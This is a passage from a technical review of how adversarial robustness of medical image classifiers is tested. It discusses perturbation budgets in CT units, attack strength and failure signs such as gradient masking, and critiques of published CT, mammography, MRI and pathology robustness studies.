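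A change of 47 HU is therefore more than twice the noise in the regular-dose chest scans and at least eight times the noise in the cleaner scans. A change of 12.5 HU is below the noise in the chest scans but at least twice the noise in the cleaner scans. Comparing a maximum change with a standard deviation is fair here because an attack that moves nearly every pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation close to $\epsilon$.

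Even the larger budget doesn't cover ordinary noise. If noise with a standard deviation of 21 HU follows a normal distribution, about one pixel in 40 will differ from the average by more than 47 HU. A second scan of the same patient would almost certainly fall outside the budget.

### Where in the pipeline the budget applies

If a tester limits changes to 47 HU in the original scan and then applies a 400 HU window, the classifier's input can change by up to 30/255. A tester who applies the limit after windowing may allow only 8/255. Both could report "a budget equivalent to 47 HU" or "8/255" without saying which window they meant.

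The conversion also fails for tissue outside the window. *Image quality assessment of pediatric chest and abdomen CT* uses a soft-tissue window centred on 50 HU and 350 HU wide, which covers −125 to 225 HU. Lung tissue at −850 HU falls below that range and appears black. An attacker who works on the windowed image can brighten the lung by 8/255, which converts to 11 HU. To get the same result from the original scan, the attacker would have to raise the lung to −114 HU, a change of 736 HU.

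Normalisation, which often follows windowing, subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation of the pixels is 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, a budget of 0.004 after normalisation is 0.001 before it. Resizing matters because the attacker may have altered a small copy of the image that exists only inside the software. To carry out the attack in a hospital, an attacker would need either access to that copy or a full-size scan that shrinks to the same altered image.

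Some attacks change the scanner's raw measurements before software reconstructs an image from them. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (2024) sets an $\ell_\infty$ limit on these changes. A small change to the measurements can cause a large change in the image, so a budget for one can't be treated as a budget for the other.

A report should therefore give the measure of change, the image size and number of channels, the range of pixel values, and where in the pipeline $\epsilon$ applies. For CT, it should also give the window and the equivalent of $\epsilon$ in HU.

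### Three cancer classifiers at four budgets

In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy fell as the budget grew. They trained separate classifiers to recognise malignant lung nodules on CT, malignant breast lesions on mammograms and brain metastases on MRI. All three used VGG16, a standard convolutional network already trained on other images. They used two-thirds of the 2,600 lung nodules, 1,696 breast lesions and 4,000 brain lesions for training and the rest for testing.

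The team attacked each classifier with FGSM, with PGD and with the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD. The iterative attacks ran for 10 steps. The full results, in a preprint titled *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (2021), include these accuracies:

| Budget $\epsilon$ | Grey levels out of 255 | CT, FGSM / PGD | Mammography, FGSM / PGD | MRI, FGSM / PGD |
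|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 52.0% / 41.8% | 47.0% / 45.4% | 77.3% / 61.4% |
| 0.002 | 0.51 | 34.6% / 26.9% | 30.0% / 27.7% | 56.4% / 24.3% |
| 0.004 | 1.02 | 31.1% / 25.6% | 24.5% / 23.9% | 43.0% / 6.4% |
| 0.006 | 1.53 | 31.6% / 25.6% | 23.9% / 23.6% | 40.4% / 6.4% |

At 0.001, PGD already cost each classifier between 31 and 34 percentage points. At 0.004, it cost the MRI classifier 87 points.

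The grey-level column assumes that pixels run from 0 to 1, as the published abstract states. According to the preprint, the team instead normalised pixels to unit variance, which would give the same $\epsilon$ a different physical size. On a 0 to 1 scale, 0.004 is about one grey level, or 6 HU with a 1,500 HU window. Saving the altered image in an 8-bit format could undo a change of 0.001, because every pixel that began at a whole grey level would round back to its original value. The later review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* repeats the accuracies at 0.004 without giving the scale.

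At a budget of 0.006, PGD reduced the mammography classifier's accuracy from 76.43% to 23.57% and the MRI classifier's from 93.64% to 6.36%. In both cases, the accuracy under attack is exactly 100% minus the original accuracy. With only two possible answers, the natural explanation is that the attack reversed every answer, including the wrong ones, which then became right. In a later study by the same team, the MRI classifier scored 50.00% on an equal mix of original and attacked images, as expected if every answer was reversed. The remaining accuracy therefore does not show that some images were safe. If the testers had left the already misclassified images alone, accuracy under attack would have been zero.

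The attack may have pushed images away from the classifier's own answers instead of the correct labels, like one of the flawed attacks that Zimmermann and colleagues examined. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers define an adversarial example that way, as any altered image that changes the classifier's answer.

Joel and colleagues also attacked classifiers of handwritten digits and small everyday photographs. At $\epsilon = 0.004$, PGD reduced accuracy on the photographs only from 86.1% to 71.9%, and hardly reduced it on the digits. They concluded that the medical classifiers were more vulnerable. Image size may explain part of the gap. The photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels and the digits 28 by 28, whereas VGG16 usually takes images of 224 by 224. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear classifiers implies that the same $\epsilon$ has a larger effect on images with more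 pixels.

### Accuracy curves

Each image has a smallest change that makes the classifier err. The true robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ is the share of images for which that change is larger than $\epsilon$, counting the change as zero if the original is already misclassified. A curve of accuracy against $\epsilon$ shows how the sizes of these changes are distributed across images, while accuracy at a single $\epsilon$ gives only the share above that value. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which ran 15 attacks against 16 defences, plots whole curves because accuracy at a few chosen budgets may not reflect a classifier's overall behaviour.

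*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) tests a network that looks for faint cylinders in CT scans of a plastic test object and scores how confident a human would be that a cylinder is there. After the team retrained the network on adversarial images, FGSM almost never changed its confidence scores at budgets up to about 0.01, but changed them in about 60% of cases at around 0.1. Testing only the smaller budgets would have made the network look almost completely robust.

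A summary can also make a defence look better than it is by mixing results from different perturbation budgets. The abstract of the 2022 paper by Joel and colleagues reports accuracies at a budget of 0.004, then reports that adversarial training raised accuracy on CT from 26.9% to 67.7%. The table above shows that the 26.9% is the PGD result at 0.002, so a reader could easily think the defence withstood attacks at twice that budget.

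Identifying the images that are easiest to attack can be useful. In the preprint, Joel and colleagues removed the 20% of test images whose classification changed most easily. For CT, PGD could change the classification of these images with a perturbation of less than 0.0003, under a tenth of a grey level. Accuracy was 81.3% on the remaining images, compared with 75.4% on the full set. The team suggested sending the easily changed images to a radiologist.

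Testers can add a curve for random changes as a control. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* plots the share of skin, retinal and chest images on which an $\ell_2$-limited pattern fooled a classifier, next to the share for random patterns. The gap between the curves shows how much of the effect comes from searching for a pattern that fools the classifier, rather than from adding any pattern at all.

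### The large-budget check

The far end of the curve can be used to test the attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with $\epsilon = 0.5$ can turn every image the same mid-grey. The classifier must then give every image the same answer, so its accuracy can't exceed 50% on a test set with equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients. At $\epsilon = 1$, the attacker can replace an image with any other, so accuracy must be zero unless the classifier gives the same answer to every possible image.

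If a classifier still scores 70% at $\epsilon = 1$, the attack isn't working, and its results at small budgets are weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommend increasing the budget until the attack succeeds on every image, and checking that the success rate rises with the budget. With a perfect search, the success rate could never fall as the budget grows, because every change allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.2.

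The FGSM curve of Balli and colleagues fails the second check. Success against the retrained network's confidence scores peaked at a budget of around 0.1, so at some larger budgets the attack missed harmful changes it had found at a smaller one. FGSM is prone to this because its single step always uses the full budget. When the team attacked the original network's ability to locate the cylinders, success did approach 100% at $\epsilon = 1$.

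Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) reports that seven steps of PGD reduced its defended model's accuracy to zero at large budgets, and takes this as a sign that there is no gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead an attack although adversarial examples exist. That conclusion is too strong, because a very large change will wreck most images even if the attack chose its direction badly. An attack can therefore reduce accuracy to zero at $\epsilon = 1$ and still search poorly for adversarial examples at 8/255.

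### Is a small change invisible?

Authors often justify a small budget by saying that radiologists couldn't see the change. On CT, that depends partly on the display window. A change of 47 HU takes up about 3% of the grey scale in a 1,500 HU lung window. In a 350 HU soft-tissue window, it takes up 13%, and what looked like faint grain in the soft tissue may become obvious. Noise can also hide a change, so one that would stand out on a clean scan may disappear in a low-dose one.

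The word "imperceptible" also covers a wide range of budgets. Balli and colleagues use it for FGSM changes from about 0.002 to 0.05, a 25-fold difference. A better test of whether the changes are visible would be to ask radiologists to pick out the altered images at their normal display settings, letting them adjust the window and zoom in.

Viewers may not suspect tampering even when a change is visible. *Diagnostic AI may be vulnerable to cyberattacks, UPMC study shows* (Healthcare IT News) reports that falsified mammograms from the University of Pittsburgh misled human experts as well as a model.

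### Can the correct diagnosis change within the budget?

A small perturbation budget is supposed to guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Carlini and colleagues describe this as an assumption and ask researchers to justify the limit they choose. Balli and colleagues state the condition formally, requiring that a human reader give the same score and location before and after the change.

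The assumption can fail for the cylinders in their test object, which are 3 to 7 mm across and differ from the background by 45 or 55 HU. An attacker with a budget of 47 HU could erase a 45 HU cylinder, and a classifier that then reported no cylinder would be right about the altered image.

No classifier can be robust at a budget of half that contrast or more. Suppose one scan has a 45 HU cylinder, a second is the same scan without it, and in a third the cylinder has a contrast of 22.5 HU. The third scan is within 22.5 HU of both others, so a classifier that was robust at that budget would have to call it both "cylinder" and "no cylinder". The 12.5 HU budget from the narrower window avoids this contradiction for these cylinders, but the 47 HU budget doesn't.

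Whether a real lesion could vanish depends on its contrast with the surrounding tissue. A solid lung nodule is usually several hundred HU denser than the air-filled lung around it, so a change of 47 HU can't remove it. A faint liver lesion may differ from normal tissue by only a few tens of HU. Small nodules are at greater risk than their density suggests, because a thick slice or a shrunken image blends them with their surroundings.

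Microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer, are an extreme case. Suppose a speck is four pixels wide, four pixels high and 100 grey levels brighter than the tissue around it, and the software shrinks the mammogram 16-fold in each direction by averaging blocks of pixels. If the speck lies within one block, it fills 16 of the block's 256 pixels, and averaging reduces its extra brightness to about 6 grey levels. An attack limited to 8/255 on the shrunken image could erase it. A radiologist could still see the speck on the full-size mammogram, but the classifier's input would no longer contain it, so missing it would be due more to the shrinking than to the classifier.

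An attacker can alter a diagnosis by changing the input to image reconstruction. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) sets a budget small enough to hide the change to the input but large enough to put a false detail into the reconstructed image. The experiments added only lines, but the paper suggests that the method could add a convincing tear to the cartilage of a healthy knee. A classifier that reported this tear would be describing the image correctly, and the error would lie in the reconstruction.

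A tester should compare a budget with the contrast of the faintest lesions that matter, at the resolution the classifier uses, before relying on it. Where $\epsilon$ exceeds half that contrast, a classifier may score low because it detects real differences, or high because it misses them. Clinicians can settle doubtful cases by labelling a sample of the altered images without seeing the originals.

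### The objection that 8/255 is too large

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers. Its best-known table tests them on 32 by 32 photographs with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, at the usual budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) criticise this budget on other grounds, arguing that it is unrealistically large because even a simple detector can recognise the altered images.

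Their detector breaks an image into patterns of different fineness with a Fourier transform, then uses an ordinary statistical classifier to separate altered images from originals. One version sees only the image, and another also sees the attacked network's internal features. On everyday photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, AutoAttack fooled an undefended network almost every time, but the share of attacks that also escaped detection depended heavily on the budget:

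| Budget | Attack succeeds | Succeeds undetected, image-only detector | Succeeds undetected, detector with internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| 2/255 | 98.5% | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| 1/255 | 100% | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.5/255 | 100% | 44.3% | 13.8% |

Resolution also mattered. At 8/255, the image-only detector missed 11% of the altered images at 32 by 32 pixels, but fewer than 1% at 128 by 128. At a small budget, the attack also succeeded more often on larger images. On photographs of faces, AutoAttack at 0.5/255 succeeded 11% of the time at 32 by 32 pixels, 28% at 64 by 64 and 62% at 128 by 128. Medical images are often larger still, so a budget borrowed from tests on tiny photographs isn't necessarily right for them.

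The results support reporting smaller budgets, but they do not justify treating 8/255 as harmless. Lorenz and colleagues used AutoAttack against only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool both, so the detector also needs to be tested under attack before anyone relies on it.

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained detectors to distinguish altered from original images for the same three kinds of cancer image. At a budget of 0.004, about an eighth of 8/255, their best detector correctly classified all the CT and mammography images and 90% of the MRI images. It did worse on smaller changes. The study has the same limitation, because its attacks targeted only the classifier.

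A budget is also a maximum, and an attacker doesn't have to use all of it. The undefended network in the table above failed on every image at 0.5/255, so an attacker allowed 8/255 could have used the same changes, which are much fainter than that budget permits.

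## Attack strength and the signs that an attack has failed

Two testers can attack the same classifier with the same images and the same budget and report very different accuracies, because one of them searched harder. The common attacks form a rough order of effort:

| Attack | Usual effort per image | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | One or more random changes | Nothing but chance |
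| FGSM | 1 gradient | A direction that raises the loss |
| Short PGD | 7 to 20 gradients | Corrections to the direction along the way |
| Long PGD with restarts | 100 or more gradients from each of several starting points | More time, and escape from a bad start |
| Auto-PGD | About 100 gradients | A step size that adjusts to progress |
| AutoAttack | Up to about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 black-box queries | A second loss function and two other ways of searching |

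This order of strength applies when the attacks use sensible settings. A well-tuned PGD attack with 20 steps can beat a badly tuned one with 1,000. Several faults can also stall an attack without being visible in the final accuracy figure.

### Why random noise is so weak

Take again a classifier whose score for the correct category is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights $w_1$ to $w_n$. FGSM finds the worst change within a budget of $\epsilon$ per pixel, which lowers the score by

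$$\epsilon\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_n|) = \epsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

If a tester instead chooses each sign by tossing a coin, the average shift is zero and its standard deviation is

$$\epsilon\sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2} = \epsilon\|w\|_2 .$$

For weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, the worst change is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ times as large as a typical random one, where $n$ is the number of pixels. A 224 by 224 grey image has 50,176 pixels, so the ratio is about 180.

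Repeating the noise barely helps. Even if an image is so fragile that a well-aimed change of a tenth of the budget would flip the diagnosis, random signs at the full budget would have to produce a shift of about 18 standard deviations to flip it. The chance of that is below 1 in $10^{69}$. Repeated noise is a workable search only for images that a well-aimed change of about a fiftieth of the budget would flip. For those images, roughly one noisy copy in 6,000 succeeds.

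Deep networks aren't linear, so these figures only give a sense of scale, but they suggest that random noise is an extremely weak attack.

### Step size, starting points and stopping

PGD's step size must suit the budget and the number of steps. Twenty steps of $\epsilon/100$ can move a pixel by no more than a fifth of $\epsilon$, so most of the budget goes unused. Very large steps move pixels back and forth between the limits of their range, and the attack may miss adversarial images that lie between those limits.

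In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD on adversarially trained networks for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, from $2\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/100$. Except at the smallest step sizes, the loss levelled off after a few steps, and at every step size it ended below what a better search reached. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength, and a flat loss curve doesn't show that the attack has found the input change that raises the loss most.

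Auto-PGD, a replacement for standard PGD, adjusts its step size automatically, so the tester chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at set points, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves its step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step size did not change at that check. After halving, it returns to the best image found so far. The large early steps explore the allowed changes, and the smaller later steps refine the best image found.

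An attack's success also depends on where it starts. PGD usually starts from random points within the budget and counts an image as fooled if any start succeeds. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, studied a related method that picks starting points by pushing the model's output scores in random directions. On 11 defended models, the directions that led to success were biased, and the bias differed between models. Their attack learns this bias in a first round and uses it to choose later starts. It also stops attacking images whose loss stays low and uses the saved steps on the rest. They report that it lowered accuracy further than existing methods did on nearly 50 defended models, with about a tenth of the steps. However, if an image survives this attack, the attack may have abandoned it early, after little searching.

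Finally, the attack program should check the image at every step and return one that fools the classifier. If PGD fools the classifier at step 12 but produces a correctly classified image by step 20, a program that checks only the last image will record a successful attack as a failure.

### The loss function

Auto-PGD improves how the attack searches, but the loss function determines what it tries to maximize. Croce and Hein compared loss functions on 43 networks trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The table gives the networks' average accuracy under each attack. The attack in the first row uses the fixed step size that most often did best, with a momentum term that carries over part of the previous step.

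| Attack | Cross-entropy | Score difference | Difference of logits ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, steps of $\epsilon/4$ | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Switching from cross-entropy to either alternative lowered average accuracy by four to six points, while switching to Auto-PGD lowered it by one or two.

The score difference is the highest score among the wrong categories minus the score of the correct one. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides this by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Logits are the scores before the softmax formula turns them into probabilities. With scores of 9 for the correct category and 4 and 1 for the others, the DLR is $-(9-4)/(9-1) = -0.625$. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the DLR unchanged, which protects the attack from a fault described below.

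Many diagnostic classifiers have only two categories, so they have no third score. AutoAttack's version of the loss, which targets one wrong category at a time, needs four categories. A tester who wants to run AutoAttack on a pneumothorax classifier must therefore replace that loss, for instance with the plain difference between the two scores, and should report the replacement.

### Gradient masking

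Saturated outputs are one cause of misleading gradients. For a classifier with two categories that gives the correct one a probability of $p$, the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L = (1-p)\left(\nabla_x z_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla_x z_{\text{correct}}\right),$$

where $z$ stands for a score. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each entry, so a small factor $1-p$ does no harm until the computer rounds it to zero. Suppose the two scores differ by 5, which gives $p = 0.993$. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes no diagnosis, but the gap becomes 500 and the wrong category's probability is about $10^{-217}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores that number as zero. Every entry of the gradient is then zero as well, and the attack never moves.

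Croce and Hein found a real network in which almost all gradient entries were zero and PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective. When they divided the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change any classification, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

Preprocessing can also remove the gradient. If the software rounds pixels to whole grey levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually rounds away, so the computed gradient is zero almost everywhere, even though a change of one full grey level still reaches the model. JPEG compression rounds in a similar way. Randomised defences change the gradient each time the tester computes it, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step. For other defences, the tester has to rewrite the attack.

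### Catastrophic overfitting

Training can mask gradients unintentionally. Adversarial training on FGSM images takes little compute, because each image needs only one gradient. In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) described a failure of this method that they called catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, the network's accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to almost zero, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. The network has learned to classify correctly the images that FGSM's single full-size step produces, but other changes within the same budget still fool it.

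Wong and colleagues reduced the risk by starting FGSM from a random point and avoiding very large steps, and they used a quick PGD check during training to catch a collapse. With these precautions, the method can work. Croce and Hein later tested Wong and colleagues' network on small everyday photographs at 8/255 and measured 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the 46.06% originally reported. But a developer who both trains and tests with FGSM can't tell a network like this from one that has collapsed.

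### Warning signs

A perfect search could never do worse with more steps, more information or a larger budget, so an attack that does is missing adversarial examples. If the model's accuracy keeps falling as the tester adds steps, the figure from the shorter run was too high. If FGSM fools more images than PGD, PGD is missing adversarial examples that a single step can find. As the check on large budgets showed, an attack that fails even when it can change the image without limit isn't working.

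A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one either, because an attacker with full access can do everything an attacker without it can. Croce and Hein's results include clear cases where the black-box attack did better. Their black-box test was Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. The table shows four networks, which Carmon, Atzmon, Xiao and Pang each published with colleagues in 2019 or 2020. All four classify small everyday photographs, and the budget was about 8/255.

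| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Square Attack | All of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

On Carmon's network, the attacks behaved as they should, with both white-box attacks lowering accuracy further than the black-box attack and by similar amounts. On Pang's network, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced accuracy to zero, while the same attack with cross-entropy left it at 89.48%, which on its own would have suggested excellent robustness. On Xiao's network, the black-box attack lowered accuracy much further than either version of Auto-PGD.

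Smaller violations are common and don't always mean that a defence is worthless. Square Attack was the strongest single attack on all nine networks that read handwritten digits. It reduced the accuracy of the digit network of Mądry and colleagues to 88.56%, while both versions of Auto-PGD reduced it to 90.57%. The white-box attacks had missed some adversarial examples, but most of the measured robustness remained.

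Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned signs like these into six automatic checks. They flag an attack if:

- gradients are missing or zero;
- the model's output for the same image changes from run to run;
- the attack passed a successful image but returned a different one;
- the loss was still rising when the attack stopped;
- the altered image fools the model that the attack used for its gradients but not the defended one;
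- the attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

The fix depends on which check an attack fails. For example, if the loss is still rising, the attack needs more steps, and if gradients are missing, it needs a smooth substitute for the part of the model that blocks them. An attack that passes all six checks may still be weak, because they detect only known faults.

Loss curves can mislead when they are compared with accuracies measured at a different attack budget. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the loss at every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two of the networks had undergone adversarial training, one at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. Under attack at 0.1, their average losses ended at 0.388 and 0.440, and their accuracies were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. Durgule concludes that loss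 curves don't reliably indicate robustness, but bases this on the networks' accuracies under attack at 0.2, which were 8.35% and 68.24%.

The study also takes the levelling-off of the loss as a sign that 20 steps were enough, but the plateaus described by Croce and Hein undermine that inference. Its record of the step at which each image first fools the model is more useful. If many images first fool the model near the last step, a longer attack would probably succeed on more of them.

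### What AutoAttack found

AutoAttack combines four attacks and fixes their settings, so a developer can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings. It first runs Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, then Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong categories in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves the image into another category, and the fourth is Square Attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks makes the model misclassify it.

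Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Of 49 classifiers without a random component, 48 had lower accuracy than their developers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. The one exception had an accuracy of 52.84% under AutoAttack and a reported accuracy of 52.81%, but its developers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. All nine results for randomised defences also fell, seven by more than 10 points.

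None of the four attacks would have been enough alone. Auto-PGD with DLR came closest, at most 12 points behind the best attack on any network. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

The errors also changed which defences looked best. Among 25 networks for small everyday photographs tested at 8/255, the two highest reported accuracies, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.45% and 26.93%, which put those networks 17th and 22nd. Carmon's network lost only three percentage points and moved into first place.

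The sample includes only defences whose developers shared their models or code, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for new defences, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it missed some adversarial examples.

Weaker attacks can be good enough for some comparisons. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored the robustness of 326 classifiers of everyday photographs by dividing the geometric mean of their accuracies under FGSM and PGD by their ordinary accuracy. They reached very similar conclusions when they used AutoAttack instead. They tested widely used models and looked for broad patterns, such as the benefit of adversarial training. Croce and Hein tested models that developers had built to defeat attacks, and a weak attack can reverse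 the ranking of such models.

The score is still a poor measure of a model's robustness. For example, a model might have an ordinary accuracy of 80% that falls to 40% under FGSM and 1% under PGD. The geometric mean of the two accuracies under attack is 6.3% and the score is about 0.08, although the PGD result shows that at most 1% of the images are safe from attack.

### Are smaller networks more robust?

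In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (2022), Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues advise practitioners who lack the means to defend against attacks to choose the smallest model that performs adequately, because it would naturally be more robust. The researchers compared a plain five-layer network with ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers. The networks looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays, melanoma in skin photographs, and three retinal conditions in optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to image cross-sections of the retina.

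The attacks were FGSM and PGD with 20 steps of $\epsilon/10$, run on about 150 images per category. Both targeted the category with the lowest predicted probability.

| Images | $\epsilon$ | Five-layer network: no attack / FGSM / PGD | ResNet-50: no attack / FGSM / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 1 | 96.4% / 88.8% / 88.4% | 96.9% / 9.4% / 0.8% |
| Skin | 0.1 | 96.4% / 92.8% / 92.6% | 95.2% / 49.1% / 43.6% |
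| Retinal OCT | 2 | 96.3% / 88.6% / 78.4% | 95.2% / 68.7% / 36.1% |

The gaps are large, but the team chose these budgets because they gave the widest margin between the most and least robust networks. The unit of $\epsilon$ is also unclear. The paper gives a pixel range of 0 to 1. On that scale, a budget of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image, so an accuracy of 88% would mean the attack was faulty. But the team trained its defended networks at budgets such as 3/255, which suggests that $\epsilon$ counts grey levels and that the X-ray budget was 1/255.

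On X-rays and skin photographs, PGD lowered the five-layer network's accuracy by less than half a point more than FGSM did. Perhaps the network is nearly linear over such small changes, so FGSM already comes close to the worst case. But saturated outputs would produce the same pattern, since they stop both attacks. Repeating the test with the score difference as the loss, or with Square Attack, would help tell these explanations apart, but the study did neither. OCT has four categories, and the least likely one is often the hardest to reach, so the OCT accuracy under attack is probably too high for every network.

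Other results in the paper also weaken the advice. The ResNets' accuracy on skin photographs under PGD did not fall steadily with size. From the fewest layers to the most, it was 53.3%, 38.2%, 41.8% and 43.6%. After adversarial training, the largest ResNet did best on OCT, with 67.95% compared with 47.28% for the smallest. The experiments support the claim that one five-layer network resisted two related attacks better than several ResNets at small budgets, but they are a weak basis for choosing a small network as protection.

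*Graph Neural Network Learning on the Pediatric Structural Connectome* (Srinivasan, Raja and colleagues, 2025) uses only FGSM to reach a similar conclusion about networks that classify maps of brain connections.

### Are transformers more robust in pathology?

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) concluded that transformers are "orders of magnitude more robust" than convolutional networks, and that large-scale use of AI in pathology should rely on them.

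Their attacks were much more varied than those of Rodriguez and colleagues. They ran FGSM, PGD, FAB, Square Attack, AutoAttack and AdvDrop, which removes detail from the image, on 450 small sections of kidney tumour slides. For two of these attacks, the table gives the share of sections on which each succeeded against networks with ordinary training.

| Budget $\epsilon$ | PGD, ResNet | PGD, transformer | AutoAttack, ResNet | AutoAttack, transformer |
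|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.4% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.00075 | 34.7% | 7.3% | 33.1% | 6.4% |
| 0.0015 | 50.2% | 14.4% | 48.7% | 13.3% |
| 0.1 | 64.0% | 60.9% | 54.9% | 55.8% |

At the three small budgets, the transformer did better under every attack, so its advantage doesn't depend on one weak attack. PGD succeeded on 14.4% of sections at a budget of 0.0015 against the transformer and 0.00025 against the ResNet. The transformer therefore withstood a change about six times as large, which is less than one order of magnitude. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all three budgets are less than half a grey level in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered image in that format could undo the attack.

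At an attack strength of 0.1, the advantage had nearly or completely disappeared. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues suggest that such attacks may have little practical relevance because people can begin to see them. But in their test with human observers, the detection threshold was 0.13 for attacks on the transformer and 0.19 for attacks on the ResNet. An attacker who wants large but unnoticed changes would therefore care most about strengths between 0.0015 and about 0.1, and the published comparison has no results in that range.

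At 0.1, AutoAttack fooled the ResNet less often than FGSM did (54.9% against 64.2%). This could be a sign that AutoAttack failed, but it may only reflect how successes were counted. Against another convolutional network in the study, Square Attack, FAB and AutoAttack all succeeded on exactly 58.00% of sections, which suggests a ceiling. If these attacks skipped sections that the network already misclassified, the ceiling would be the network's ordinary accuracy, and they would have fooled it on every section it had classified correctly. FGSM and PGD could score higher by also changing answers that were already wrong. In that case, the transformer also had no robustness left at 0.1.

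Adversarial training made at least as much difference as the choice of architecture. At an attack strength of 0.0015, PGD succeeded on 6.7% of sections against an adversarially trained ResNet and on 14.4% against the transformer with ordinary training.

A later attack gives further reason not to treat transformers as inherently safe. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added one fixed noise pattern to every image and lowered the accuracy of seven large pathology models, mostly transformers. Accuracy fell by 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points on one set of tumour images that they had not used to build the pattern. The pattern's limit was 20, presumably in grey levels out of 255, about 50 times the largest of the three small budgets above. The attack also disrupted two convolutional networks, so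 the result doesn't contradict the earlier ranking at tiny budgets.

### FGSM in a clinical security audit

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) presents a benchmark in which AI agents audit clinical prediction models. The models work on tables of measurements instead of images, but the audit shows how one weak attack can affect an overall verdict. Resistance to FGSM accounts for 35% of each model's score out of 100. This component is 1 minus the fall in AUROC under attack, measured on 100 test cases.

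The best-defended models consist of many decision trees. A tree gives the same output across whole ranges of input values, so it has no useful gradient. The auditor therefore fits a logistic regression, a simple linear model, to 30% of the training data and uses its gradients to attack the trees. Under this attack, the adversarially trained tree models scored a perfect 1.000 on both the breast tumour and intensive care datasets. Eniolade acknowledges that the training may have worked or that the substitute model may never have found a harmful direction, and that the evaluation can't distinguish between the two. The same method lowered the scores of other tree-based models to 0.521 and 0.324, so it can work against trees. But the defended models were trained on FGSM images, and the audit tested them only with FGSM.

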